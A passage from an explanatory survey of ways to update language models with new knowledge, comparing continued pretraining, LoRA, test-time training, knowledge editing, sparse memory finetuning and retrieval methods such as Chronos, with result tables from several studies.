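| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,870 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2,000 | +0.07 | +0.04 |
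| OLMo2 1B | 2,740 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,800 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7,260 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The average gain was 0.043 on questions from after the cutoff and 0.027 on earlier ones. These results are for each model's best learning rate, so the gains are probably slightly larger than a developer should expect. Repeated runs differed by up to 0.015, so the smallest changes in the table could be noise.

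Models originally trained on fewer tokens per parameter tended to gain more. Öncel and colleagues suggest that heavily trained models have less room to learn. With only six models and one clear exception, Llama 3.1 8B, the pattern could easily be due to chance.

The researchers didn't add any replay, but the crawls contained some anyway, because most of the pages came from addresses that Common Crawl had visited before. This is the researchers' main explanation for why knowledge of earlier events improved.

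### How much of the gain is new knowledge

A higher score on recent news doesn't prove that a model learned what happened. Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions from pages published after the last training crawl, so the training text could not have reported the events. Five of the six models still improved on these questions, and the average gain across all six was 0.028, about two thirds of the gain on the main set of post-cutoff questions.

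Some of this improvement may come from newer background knowledge, since a model trained on news about this year's candidates can better predict next month's election. Some may be unrelated to the news. Gemma's macro F1 on true-or-false questions from after its cutoff rose from 0.49 to 0.60, but its accuracy rose only from 56% to 60%. Macro F1 penalises a model that gives the same answer too often, so much of the gain in macro F1 probably came from a better balance between "true" and "false" answers.

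Another test also found no strong evidence that the models had memorised individual articles. They improved about as much on questions written from pages in the training data as on the other questions. The study therefore suggests that continued pretraining makes a model somewhat better informed about a period, but it is weaker evidence that the model would learn a particular fact, such as who now runs Alder Rail.

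### Effects on other abilities

Every model's average accuracy on 13 general tests stayed within one percentage point of the original, but some individual scores changed more. OLMo2 7B's accuracy fell from 64% to 58% on a test of common sense and from 92% to 88% on basic arithmetic, but rose from 79% to 84% on reading comprehension.

The best learning rate depended on the goal. When the researchers trained Gemma at nine rates, its score on news questions peaked at 0.00003 and was below the original model's at 0.0003, the highest rate they tried. Its average on general tests was still rising at that highest rate. The researchers recommend 0.00003 for updating facts, but that is too high for some models. OLMo2 1B did slightly worse than the original at nearly that rate and much better at 0.000001.

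Training on more text made little difference. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma did equally well with 6 billion and 40 billion tokens, and only OLMo2 1B scored higher with the larger set, by about 0.02. Gemma did no better after seven passes over the smaller set than after one. In the two models tracked during training, scores stopped improving within the first third of the run. This suggests that developers could update models often with short training runs.

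To test repeated updates, the researchers split the text into three six-month periods and trained Llama 3.2 3B on each in turn. Its score on events before 2024 barely changed, from 0.536 to 0.535. Its score on events from the first half of 2025 rose from 0.507 to 0.589, almost the same as the 0.591 it reached after a single update on all the text. Three rounds are far fewer than the 113 in TiC-LM, where forgetting became serious only after several years.

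### Training a small addition to the weights

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a smaller set of numbers to add to them. A layer of a network typically holds its weights in a large table, or matrix, *W*. LoRA replaces it with

*W* + (*α*/*r*) *BA*

where *B* is a tall, narrow matrix and *A* is a short, wide one. The rank *r* is their shared narrow dimension, and *α* sets the size of the change. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 128, *A* and *B* together contain about 1 million.

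On questions from after the cutoff, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.484 before the update and 0.540 after ordinary continued pretraining. LoRA reached 0.525 at rank 128 and 0.534 at rank 256. It needed less memory but was no faster, because every token still had to pass through the whole network. LoRA also leaves the original weights unchanged, so developers can remove the added weights if an update goes wrong.

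### Repeating post-training

Developers generally update the base model, the version before post-training, because further training on web pages could weaken a chatbot's ability to follow instructions. They then have to repeat the post-training, which could in principle erase some of what the update added.

Öncel and colleagues tested this with two common stages: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo2 7B answered 53% of all the news questions correctly with the update and 48% without it. After preference training, the figures were 54% and 48%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best updated version scored 54% after supervised fine-tuning, and the version without the update scored 51%. Preference training then slightly reduced the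 updated version's macro F1.

### How a model can improve and still lose facts

An average can rise even when many individual answers get worse. Öncel and colleagues counted the questions that each model got right only after the update, which they call acquisition, and those it got right only before, which they call forgetting. Both are shares of all the questions. Across 191 pairs of measurements, the best-fitting line was

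forgetting = 0.60 × acquisition + 0.025

If an update corrects 20% of all answers, the line predicts that 0.60 × 20% + 2.5% = 14.5% will become wrong, for a net gain of 5.5 percentage points. A model that answered 550 of 1,000 questions correctly before the update would gain 200 correct answers and lose 145, so its total would rise to 605 even though it lost 26% of its earlier correct answers.

The researchers can therefore report no catastrophic forgetting, because that term refers to a severe overall loss, but someone who asks about one of the 145 facts will still find the new version worse. Small updates may not be worthwhile, because on the line, an update breaks even when 6.25% of answers become newly right. Below that, it loses more right answers than it gains.

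Individual models can do better or worse than the line. On true-or-false questions about events before each model's cutoff, OLMo2 1B got 20.0% newly right and 12.3% newly wrong, while Llama 3.2 1B got 7.7% newly right and 10.2% newly wrong.

Öncel and colleagues explain the link between gains and losses by overlapping storage, as in the two-weight example. Guessing could also explain it. If a model guesses at random on true-or-false questions before and after an update, about 25% of its answers will change from wrong to right and 25% from right to wrong, even though it has learned and forgotten nothing. These models often scored close to chance, so the line probably overstates how many facts they lost and gained. Asking each question in several ways would help to separate lost facts from changed guesses.

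### AI-written text in new crawls

Newer crawls contain more text written by language models. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots through an AI-writing detector. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of the pages showed significant signs of AI authorship or editing, up from about 1% before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Most of those early detections were probably mistakes.

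The share is higher among new pages, which matter most for an update. Of the July 2026 pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI writing. Pew Research Center, which conducted the study, cautions that only 10–15% of pages carry a date, so this group may not represent the web as a whole. FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026) summarises a different study that also found about 35% for websites newly published by mid-2025.

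Estimates for articles are even higher. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports an analysis by Graphite, a search-marketing company, that found AI-written and human-written articles had been about equally common since November 2024. Search Engine Journal attributes most of the difference to the samples, because the Pew figures also cover forums, home pages and category pages, where people have less reason to use AI.

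The share of AI text also varied by domain. In the first half of 2026, it was about 9% for .com addresses, 5% for .org and 1% for .edu and .gov. A developer who selects pages by quality may therefore end up with a much smaller share of AI text than the crawl contains, or a larger one if the filter favours smooth, explanatory prose.

AI-written pages could harm an update by repeating the errors the update is supposed to correct. Suppose a chatbot wrongly gives the museum's founding year as 1931 and a travel site publishes the answer. The next crawl then includes that page, and training on it strengthens the mistake. Likewise, a page written in October by a model with a June cutoff could name Alder Rail's former chief executive as the current one, although the page's date would make it look up to date. Researchers also worry about model collapse, in which models trained largely on other models'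 output lose quality and variety.

The evidence that AI-generated text in new crawls is already harming models is weak. Öncel and colleagues trained models on crawls from 2024 and 2025, when AI text was already common, and the models' general abilities stayed about the same. This suggests that new crawls are still usable, but the models were small, the training runs were short, and the researchers did not measure how much AI text their filtered data contained.

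A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same crawl, one with the AI-written pages and one with an equal amount of human writing on the same subjects. Until someone runs that test, replay offers some protection by diluting the AI-written text. If 35% of the new text is AI-written and half of the training mixture comes from crawls made before ChatGPT, AI-written text makes up only 17.5% of the mixture. But replay cannot correct an error about a recent event, because the older crawls contain nothing about it.

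## Updating a model's weights from individual documents

Training on new web crawls brings a model up to date several months at a time. A developer could in principle also train a model on a single page, such as Alder Rail's announcement of its new chief executive, the day it appears. This is online updating in the strict sense, which makes a small change to the weights after each stretch of text. The method reliably improves prediction of the text at hand, but getting the model to answer questions about the page a week later is much harder.

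### Dynamic evaluation

Tests of language models normally keep the weights fixed. In dynamic evaluation, the weights change as the model works through the test text. Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, divided the text into segments of five words. The model first predicts a segment with its current weights, and that prediction counts towards its score. Only then does the program take a training step on the segment, so the model gets no credit for words it has already trained on. A simple version of the update is

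*θ*ᵢ = *θ*ᵢ₋₁ − *η*∇*L*(*s*ᵢ) + *λ*(*θ*₀ − *θ*ᵢ₋₁)

where *θ*ᵢ₋₁ stands for the weights before the update and *θ*₀ for the weights from ordinary training. *L*(*s*ᵢ) is the loss on segment *i*, ∇*L* is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and *η* is the learning rate. The last term pulls the weights back towards their original values at a rate *λ*.

Suppose a weight started at 0.50 and now stands at 0.60, with a gradient of −0.5, *η* at 0.1 and *λ* at 0.02. The gradient step adds 0.05 and the pull towards 0.50 subtracts 0.002, which gives 0.648. If the gradient for this weight were zero in later segments, half of its deviation from 0.50 would disappear after about 34 segments, or 170 words. The method therefore favours recent text and gradually erases what the model learned from older text.

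The models were small LSTMs, an older type of network that keeps a running summary of the text. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, the best version of the method lowered the perplexity of a model with 33 million parameters from 66.1 to 44.3. The method works because words and names that have appeared once in a text are likely to appear again, so it would have helped less on shuffled facts.

Researchers now use the broader term test-time training for methods that change a model's weights or other internal state while it is in use.

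### Better prediction without recall

*Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation* (Rannen-Triki, Bornschein et al., 2024) applied the method to models with 150 million to 1 billion parameters. The researchers ran 100 old books through a model, one after another. Perplexity was about 9.6 with fixed weights and 9.3 with continuous updating. It fell to 9.0 when they restored the original weights at the start of each book, because what the model had learned from one book often made it worse at predicting the opening of the next. The researchers expect weights to be better suited to storing a text's style and topic, and the context window to storing its details.

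Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, tested this division on newer models by updating some of the weights in their later layers as they processed a document. With the previous 2,000 tokens in its input, Qwen3-1.7B had a perplexity of 22.0 on a set of books. Extending the input to 32,000 tokens made almost no difference, but updating the weights lowered perplexity to 18.6.

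The updates did not help models find information. In a test that hides items in a long text, Qwen3-4B scored 81% with the whole text in its input and 18% with only the last 2,000 tokens. When Saka updated the weights on the whole text and then supplied only the last 2,000 tokens, the score was still 18%. A 27-billion-parameter model also recovered essentially none of the score it lost when its input was shortened, although its design gave it less to gain from the updates. According to Saka, this is because a few training steps on the later layers make a document's vocabulary and style more likely but do not link a particular question to its answer.

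Other researchers have trained models specifically to use such updates and report better retrieval. The result therefore applies to models without this training, such as an existing chatbot to which a developer wants to add today's news.

### Why one reading seldom teaches a fact

In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested recall with invented access codes, which no model could have known or guessed. They used LoRA to take one training step on a sentence that stated a code, then asked for the code without showing the sentence. In models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the loss on the correct answer fell by 0.50–0.67, enough to make a token 1.7 to 2 times as probable. Yet none of the models produced a correct code in 48 attempts, whether the question was direct, reworded or delayed.

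Retrieval produced the same gap between perplexity and accuracy in small models: the right answer became more probable, but a wrong one stayed ahead.

A stronger update did produce recall, with the 1.7-billion-parameter model answering 73% of direct questions and 54% of reworded ones. But its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 98% to 10%, a loss that measuring recall alone would not have revealed.

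Saka found a similar trade-off with repeated training on a sentence. After 20 passes over each fact, Qwen3-4B could complete every sentence in its original wording but answered only half of the reworded questions. Training on 30 facts in sequence lowered its score on school mathematics from 86.5% to 48.5%. Much of that loss came from answers that omitted the required marker, but the score still fell from 86% to 72% under lenient grading. The 27-billion-parameter model answered 78% of reworded questions when they were laid out like its training text, but only 30% in the ordinary chat format. It answered 80% in the chat format when the input included the fact.

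A model trained on "A is B" also often struggles with "B is A", a problem known as the reversal curse. After training on a sentence that begins with Alder Rail and ends with the new chief executive's name, a model might name her when asked who runs the company but fail to say which company she runs. *Online Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes another failure from earlier work, in which a model retained a fact from a document but gave it as the answer to the wrong question. Such a model might learn 1926 from the museum's page but give it as the year the museum moved to its present building.

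A model can recite a rule without being able to apply it. Saka trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the statement of a rule for classifying groups of three whole numbers. The model repeated the statement perfectly but classified new examples no better than chance. Saka then put the rule in the model's input, recorded its judgments on many examples, and trained the model to make the same judgments without the rule. After this training, the model classified almost as well without the rule in its input as with it, and its mathematics scores barely changed.

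### Rewriting a document before training

Widely known facts appear on the web in many forms, which gives a model many ways to learn them. Synthetic continued pretraining creates that variety for a small set of documents. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) used 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, has GPT-4 Turbo list the people, places and ideas in a document, then write about how pairs and groups of three are related in that document. Ten such items form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so even a short text can yield 165 different passages.

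The researchers generated 455 million tokens this way, 350 for every token of the originals. They trained Llama 3 8B on the result, with some replay of general text, and asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the documents. Its accuracy without access to the documents rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original documents alone slightly lowered accuracy. Training on simple paraphrases helped, but adding more of them raised accuracy much less than adding more EntiGraph text.

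Yang and colleagues explain the difference with a model of knowledge as links between items. Suppose one paragraph of Alder Rail's announcement names the port company that the new chief executive comes from, and another names the city where that company is based. Training on the announcement might teach both links without teaching the connection between the chief executive and the city. EntiGraph can generate a passage that states this connection. The method cannot supply a fact that the document neither states nor implies, and if the model generating the passages misinterprets the document, training will repeat the mistake in many forms.

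Retrieval still did better than the additional training alone. With a search over the original documents, the Llama model scored 60.4% without the additional training and 62.6% with it. Training alone gave about 80% of the improvement that retrieval gave.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method that trains a model to write its own training data. The model first writes several sets of implications of a passage. SEAL trains a temporary copy of the model on each set with LoRA, then tests the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. It then trains the original model to write sets more like the one that produced the best score. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on such questions after training on one passage or on 200 together.

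| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and implications after SEAL training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training a small model on a passage alone taught it almost nothing. With SEAL, the model wrote more useful training text for itself than the much stronger GPT-4.1 did. After training on that text, it still got more than half of the questions about the passages wrong, even though the passages were easy and it could understand them when they were in its input.

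SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every passage it practises on, and each trial update takes 30–45 seconds. With five sets for each of 50 passages, one round of practice would take two to three hours if the trials ran one after another. Better training text also does not prevent forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on a series of passages, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined.

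### Updating only a few memory slots

Ordinary training changes weights that the network also uses for other facts. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) reduced this overlap by using a model with a memory layer. The layer contains a table of a million slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, the network runs four parallel searches, each finding the 32 slots whose keys best match the network's current state, and combines the values of those slots. It does not use the other slots for that token.

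Training only the slots that a new fact uses might seem sufficient, but the researchers found that this still caused serious forgetting. Some of those slots help with grammar or general knowledge and matter for almost every text. The method therefore looks for slots that the new text uses often and other text uses rarely. It scores each slot *i* by

*score*(*i*) = [*c*(*i*) / Σ *c*(*j*)] × ln[(*N* + 1) / (*n*(*i*) + 1)]

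where *c*(*i*) is how often the new batch of text uses the slot, the sum covers all slots, *N* is the number of batches of ordinary text in a background sample, and *n*(*i*) is how many of them use the slot. Search engines use the same kind of formula, called TF-IDF, to find the distinctive words in a document.

Suppose the background sample has 1,000 batches. A slot that helps with grammar accounts for 1% of the new batch's use and appears in 999 background batches, so its score is 0.01 × ln(1001/1000), or about 0.00001. Another slot accounts for 0.2% of the use but appears in only nine background batches, so its score is 0.002 × ln(1001/10), or about 0.009. The program updates the second slot but not the first. For single facts, it updates the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes the rest of the model.

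Lin and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 1,000 trivia facts, presented one at a time in batches of paraphrases. They measured forgetting with Natural Questions, which covers other facts. The model's score, based on word overlap with the right answers, fell by 89% after full finetuning, which changes all the weights, and by 71% after LoRA. It fell by only 11% after sparse memory finetuning, although the model learned the new facts at least as well. LoRA's additions affect the processing of every token, so even a small update can cause widespread interference.

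The three methods used different optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes. This explains part of the gap, but the sparse method still caused less forgetting when all three used the same optimiser. A second test used paragraphs from Wikipedia articles, which the researchers had first expanded with generated text. The sparse method again matched the other two on learning and caused less forgetting.

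Most existing models have no memory layers. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added them to Qwen2.5-0.5B by replacing parts of three layers. This damaged the model, so they first trained the new layers on general conversations to restore its abilities. As an alternative to TF-IDF, they also tried scoring each memory slot by comparing its share of use in the new batch with its share in ordinary text. TF-IDF caused less forgetting when the model learned from one set of trivia questions, but the new score did better on another. Sparse updates generally preserved other abilities better than full finetuning. However, a half-billion-parameter model is a weak test of whether developers could convert a large one without lasting damage.

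### Editing single facts

Knowledge editing aims to change one fact without a series of training steps. ROME, a method from 2022, treats a layer in the middle of the network as a lookup table. The layer takes in a vector that represents the subject, such as Alder Rail, and outputs a vector that carries associated facts. ROME first finds the output that would make the model give the new answer, then calculates a change to the layer's weights that produces that output. The change has the same form as a LoRA update of rank 1. MEMIT, its successor, inserts many facts at once.

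In the earlier two-weight example, where the new question produced 0.6 instead of −1, a single calculation gives the smallest change that corrects it:

(1, 0) + (−1 − 0.6) × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.04, −1.28)

Training on the new question alone reached the same weights, which spoil the old answer. ROME instead uses statistics about the layer's usual inputs to find an edit that changes the layer's outputs for those inputs as little as possible. In the example, it would change only the second weight. A real layer has so many inputs that a single edit can't avoid affecting some of them, and the small effects add up. Saka cites earlier research in which edits to less than 1% of a model's parameters destroyed general abilities.

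*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when edits accumulate. Older collections of edits contained at most about 20,000 facts, many of them invented. The researchers built WikiBigEdit by comparing successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024 and turning the changes into 506,035 questions. That is about 3,350 changes a day, even after filters removed many unsuitable ones.

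Besides checking whether a model repeats the new answer, the collection includes reworded questions and questions that check whether the model's answers about similar facts have stayed the same. Other questions require combining two updated facts, such as one asking for the manufacturer of the product that podcasts take their name from. Before any updates, the models tested failed on 82% of the main questions. Not all of these failures are due to outdated knowledge, since editors also add old facts to Wikidata, such as the name of Omar Khayyám's doctoral adviser.

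Thede and colleagues found that editing methods that work on small collections do not transfer well to this scale. Retrieval could do better, and so could continued finetuning combined with model merging, which averages the weights of different versions of a model. Editing may still be useful for a few urgent corrections, but it is a poor way to keep up with thousands of changes a day.

### Temporary updates and consolidation

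Another way to avoid accumulated damage is to store each document's update separately. *Retrievable Gradients* (Su, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, ReGrad, that computes a gradient for every passage in a collection and saves it alongside the text. When a question arrives, ReGrad retrieves the most relevant passages, applies their gradients to a small set of added weights, answers, and restores the original values. Before building the store, the researchers train the added weights so that a single gradient step on a passage helps the model answer questions about it rather than just repeat its wording.

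The table shows a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, averaged over nine tests of general, legal and medical knowledge.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original model, no documents | 31.4 |
| Continued training on the documents | 29.6 |
| Finetuned to answer questions, no documents | 51.4 |
| Finetuned to answer questions, with retrieved passages | 53.5 |
| ReGrad, no passages in the input | 59.2 |
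| ReGrad, with passages in the input | 63.4 |

Most of ReGrad's 28-point lead over the original model probably comes from practice at answering questions, because finetuning without documents raised the score by 20 points. ReGrad beat that finetuned model by about 8 points, which is the more informative comparison. ReGrad also depends on search, as ordinary retrieval does. If the system retrieves the gradient of the 2024 profile of Alder Rail, that gradient will push the model towards the old name.

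*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) instead aims for lasting memory, using some groups of weights that change quickly and others that change slowly. From time to time, new input stops and the program activates unused weights in a slower group. It then trains the enlarged network to imitate the network as it was before, which moves recent knowledge into the new weights and leaves the older ones intact. In a second stage, the model generates its own practice material and trains on it. The researchers report that tests of learning new facts and successive tasks support the approach. The weights can still hold only a limited amount, because each round needs room for more active ones.

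Few studies of test-time training have tested lasting memory directly. Song and colleagues examined 24 papers on test-time training and related kinds of memory. Most measured prediction of nearby text, performance on a task or the ability to compress a long input. The researchers argue that a test of whether a model has learned a fact should remove the original text and ask about the fact later, in different words. It should also check whether unrelated answers have changed and what happens when a correction contradicts the first statement. In their own test of corrections, a one-step update produced neither the old code nor the new one in any of the 72 cases. A separate written memory that replaced old entries produced only the new code in 68 of them.

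Most of the evidence on lasting updates comes from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and Saka tested models only up to 27 billion. Larger models might need fewer repetitions, since Carlini and colleagues found that they memorise more of their training text word for word. But the small models could also memorise text verbatim well before they could answer a reworded question.

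## Retrieval and weight updates compared: accuracy and cost

An organisation with a few hundred new documents can index them for retrieval or train a model on them. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) was an early direct comparison of the two. The researchers collected Wikipedia articles about US events from August to November 2023, after the training cutoffs of the three 7-billion-parameter models they tested. They used GPT-4 to write 910 four-option questions from the articles. They then indexed the articles, continued next-token training on them, or did both. In one version of the training, they added ten paraphrases of every passage.

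| Model | Neither | Retrieval only | Training on articles | Training with paraphrases | Paraphrases and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 87.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 82.6% |

Retrieval was much more accurate than continued training. Training on the articles alone taught two of the models very little and lowered Llama 2's accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. Training on more paraphrases always helped, but all three models did worse with training and retrieval together than with retrieval alone.

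The test suited retrieval because every question came from a passage in the index. On exam questions about older knowledge, the gap was smaller. For example, Mistral's anatomy score rose from 55.6% to 68.1% with retrieval and to 57.0% with training.

*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison, using more than 10,000 questions about events in 2024 that each required combining several facts. Mistral 7B scored 27.6% unaided, 32.0% after continued pretraining, 65.4% with retrieval, and 81.3% after supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers about the same events.

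That last figure is hard to interpret because some test questions probably asked for facts that the training questions had already covered. Different language models wrote the two sets of questions, but both worked from the same short passages. Continued pretraining may also have been at a disadvantage. The researchers cut the articles into chunks of 1,000 tokens, but their general settings limited training sequences to 300. If that limit applied here, the model was not trained on most of the text.

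### Facts that change more than once

These tests used new facts, whereas Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, studied facts that kept changing. They followed people, companies and other subjects on Wikipedia from 1 January 2024 to 31 October 2025, in ten areas such as politics, sport and company leadership. They recorded 513 dated facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. The title of world's richest person has seven entries because it passed back and forth between four men.

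| Question type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | 111 | Who was the richest person in March 2014? |
| One date | 513 | Who was the richest person on 20 August 2025? |
| Several dates | 218 | Who held the title at any point in 2024? |
| Several sources | 59 | Which company's share surge cost Elon Musk the title on 10 September 2025? |
| Common sense | 817 | What is the brightest star in the night sky? |

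The researchers tested three editing methods and LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested three kinds of retrieval on Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. Plain RAG searches once. ReAct lets the model search up to three times and decide after each search whether it has enough information. The third, Chronos, is their own method. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

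| Method | Historical | One date | Several dates | Several sources | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | | |
| No update | 45.9% | 11.3% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 45.5% |
| ROME | 10.8% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 44.9% |
| MEMIT | 25.2% | 8.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 42.6% |
| WISE | 46.8% | 11.1% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 46.5% |
| LoRA | 35.1% | 71.2% | 4.1% | 10.2% | 40.3% |
| Plain RAG | 10.8% | 80.3% | 39.9% | 16.9% | 45.4% |
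| ReAct | 6.3% | 64.5% | 47.2% | 32.2% | 48.0% |
| Chronos | 50.5% | 92.4% | 63.8% | 61.0% | 50.6% |
| **GPT-4o** | | | | | |
| No update | 61.3% | 14.8% | 3.2% | 5.1% | 67.3% |
| Plain RAG | 9.9% | 86.7% | 50.5% | 25.4% | 64.9% |
| ReAct | 7.2% | 93.4% | 56.4% | 45.8% | 69.9% |
| Chronos | 64.0% | 96.3% | 66.5% | 71.2% | 71.4% |

ROME and MEMIT, which write new facts directly into the weights, made the model worse at nearly every type of question. WISE, a later method for long series of edits, had little effect. Asked who was the richest person on five dates in 2024, the model edited with WISE named Elon Musk for every date, which was correct for two of them. Each edit replaces the previous answer, so the model has no record of when each answer was true.

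The model learned many single facts through LoRA, and its accuracy on questions about one date came within ten points of plain RAG's. But it could rarely combine those facts, and it correctly answered only 4.1% of questions about several dates.

### How Chronos works

Chronos first has the model pick out the subjects and dates in a question. It then searches for facts about each subject and ranks them by

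*score* = *α* · *similarity* + (1 − *α*) · exp(−Δ/*τ*)

where Δ is the number of days between the fact's date and the period the question asks about. If the fact falls within that period, Δ is zero. The constant *α* sets the balance between relevance and date, and *τ* sets how quickly a fact loses value with distance in time. Liu and colleagues used 0.75 and 180 days.

Suppose a user asks on 15 October 2026 who runs Alder Rail. A profile of the former chief executive, dated 15 October 2024, has a similarity of 0.80 to the question, and the company's announcement of 31 August 2026 has 0.70.

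| Passage | Δ | Date term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, 2024 | 730 days | 0.017 | 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.017 = 0.604 |
| Announcement, 2026 | 45 days | 0.779 | 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.779 = 0.720 |

The profile would win on similarity alone, but the announcement wins on the combined score.

The formula favors documents dated close to the time asked about, whether or not they were true at that time. If the user asks who ran the company on 15 August 2026, two weeks before the change, the announcement still scores higher than the profile, 0.754 to 0.606, although the profile has the right name. Chronos can recover from this because it keeps several facts in date order, which lets the model rule out the later appointment.

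Chronos also prompts the model for relevant older facts from its own weights. It then looks for gaps, which the model can fill with another search or from memory. The model then receives one timeline of all the facts and a separate timeline for each subject. In the question about Elon Musk, the search found that Larry Ellison had taken the title on the day Oracle's share price reached $328. The retrieved facts did not connect Ellison to Oracle, but the model added that he had co-founded the company and gave the right answer.

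### What the results say about plain RAG

GPT-4o's score on historical questions fell from 61.3% without documents to 9.9% with plain RAG. The index held only facts from 2024 and 2025, and the prompt restricted the model to the retrieved facts. For a question about March 2014, the model therefore had nothing relevant to retrieve and was not allowed to use what it remembered. This is a simpler explanation for the drop than a weakness of traditional retrieval, which is how Liu and colleagues interpret such results.

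The researchers' own tests support this explanation. When they removed the step in which Chronos prompts the model for older facts, GPT-4o's historical score fell from 64.0% to 6.3%, about the same as with ReAct. A prompt that let the model use its own knowledge, or an index that included older articles, would probably have prevented most of the loss.

Plain RAG's low scores on questions about several dates are again partly due to the set-up. It retrieved four facts per question, but the list of the richest people of 2024 draws on five. Chronos searches separately for each subject and collected eight facts for the Oracle question, so some of its lead over plain RAG probably comes from having more evidence. The arrangement of the facts also mattered. Without the separate timelines for each subject, GPT-4o scored 17 points lower on questions about several dates and 20 points lower on those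 about several sources. Date-aware ranking added 9 and 12 points respectively, though the 12-point gain amounts to seven questions because only 59 questions involved several sources.

All three models have cutoffs in 2023, because a newer model might have known the answers. Developers have since trained models to plan and repeat searches, and such models might need less help from a system like Chronos. The index was also unusually clean, with only 513 short, dated statements. Finding the right entry there is much easier than finding it on the web, where many pages have no date and some are wrong.

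### Why narrow training loses more

After LoRA training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39 of the 111 historical questions correctly, down from 51. By contrast, Öncel and colleagues found almost no average loss when they trained models on new web crawls, and most of their models improved on older events. LoRA is unlikely to explain the difference, because it worked nearly as well as ordinary training in their study.

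The training text differed far more. A crawl contains billions of tokens across every subject, including many older pages that act as replay. Liu and colleagues trained for five passes on a narrow set of facts and mention no replay.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) show that the form of the training text strongly affects how well a model retains facts. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder. When they repeated each fact in two fixed formats, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts after training on the last one. When they instead used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it answered 46% correctly.

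In another experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact, then ten others, and then tested it on the first to separate the effects of training on a fact from those of later training.

| How the model learned the first fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How the model learned the later facts affected the result, but how it had learned the first fact made no clear difference. Training on a few repeated sentences may push the model towards a narrow way of answering that makes its other answers worse, while varied text leaves it more flexible. Training the LoRA updates to overlap less did not clearly help.

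The two studies' results also differ partly because of how they were measured. Even OLMo2 7B, the model that improved most in the tests by Öncel and colleagues, got 9.3% of older true-or-false questions wrong after previously answering them correctly, but larger gains outweighed that loss. Their questions also offered answers to choose from, whereas the historical questions required an exact name, which a model is more likely to miss when its memory has weakened slightly.

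### Combining retrieval with training

If training and retrieval supplied different knowledge, their gains would add up. Several teams have tested whether they do, using training text that language models generated from the documents. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), which introduced EntiGraph, used articles and stories. *Synthesize-on-Graph* (2025) tested a method that links facts across documents on news from late 2023. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combined generated documents with generated questions and answers. The first row of the table below comes from the 2023 comparison with paraphrases.

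| Test | Neither | Training only | Retrieval only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues, news, Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 58.8% | 87.5% | 83.0% |
| Yang and colleagues (EntiGraph), articles and stories, Llama 3 8B | 39.5% | 56.2% | 60.4% | 62.6% |
| *Synthesize-on-Graph*, news, Llama 3 8B | 55.3% | 73.2% | 73.5% | 70.7% |
| Han and colleagues, articles and stories, Llama 3.1 8B | – | 68.2% | 65.3% | 69.7% |
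| Han and colleagues, medical documents, Llama 3.1 8B | – | 71.2% | 70.0% | 80.3% |
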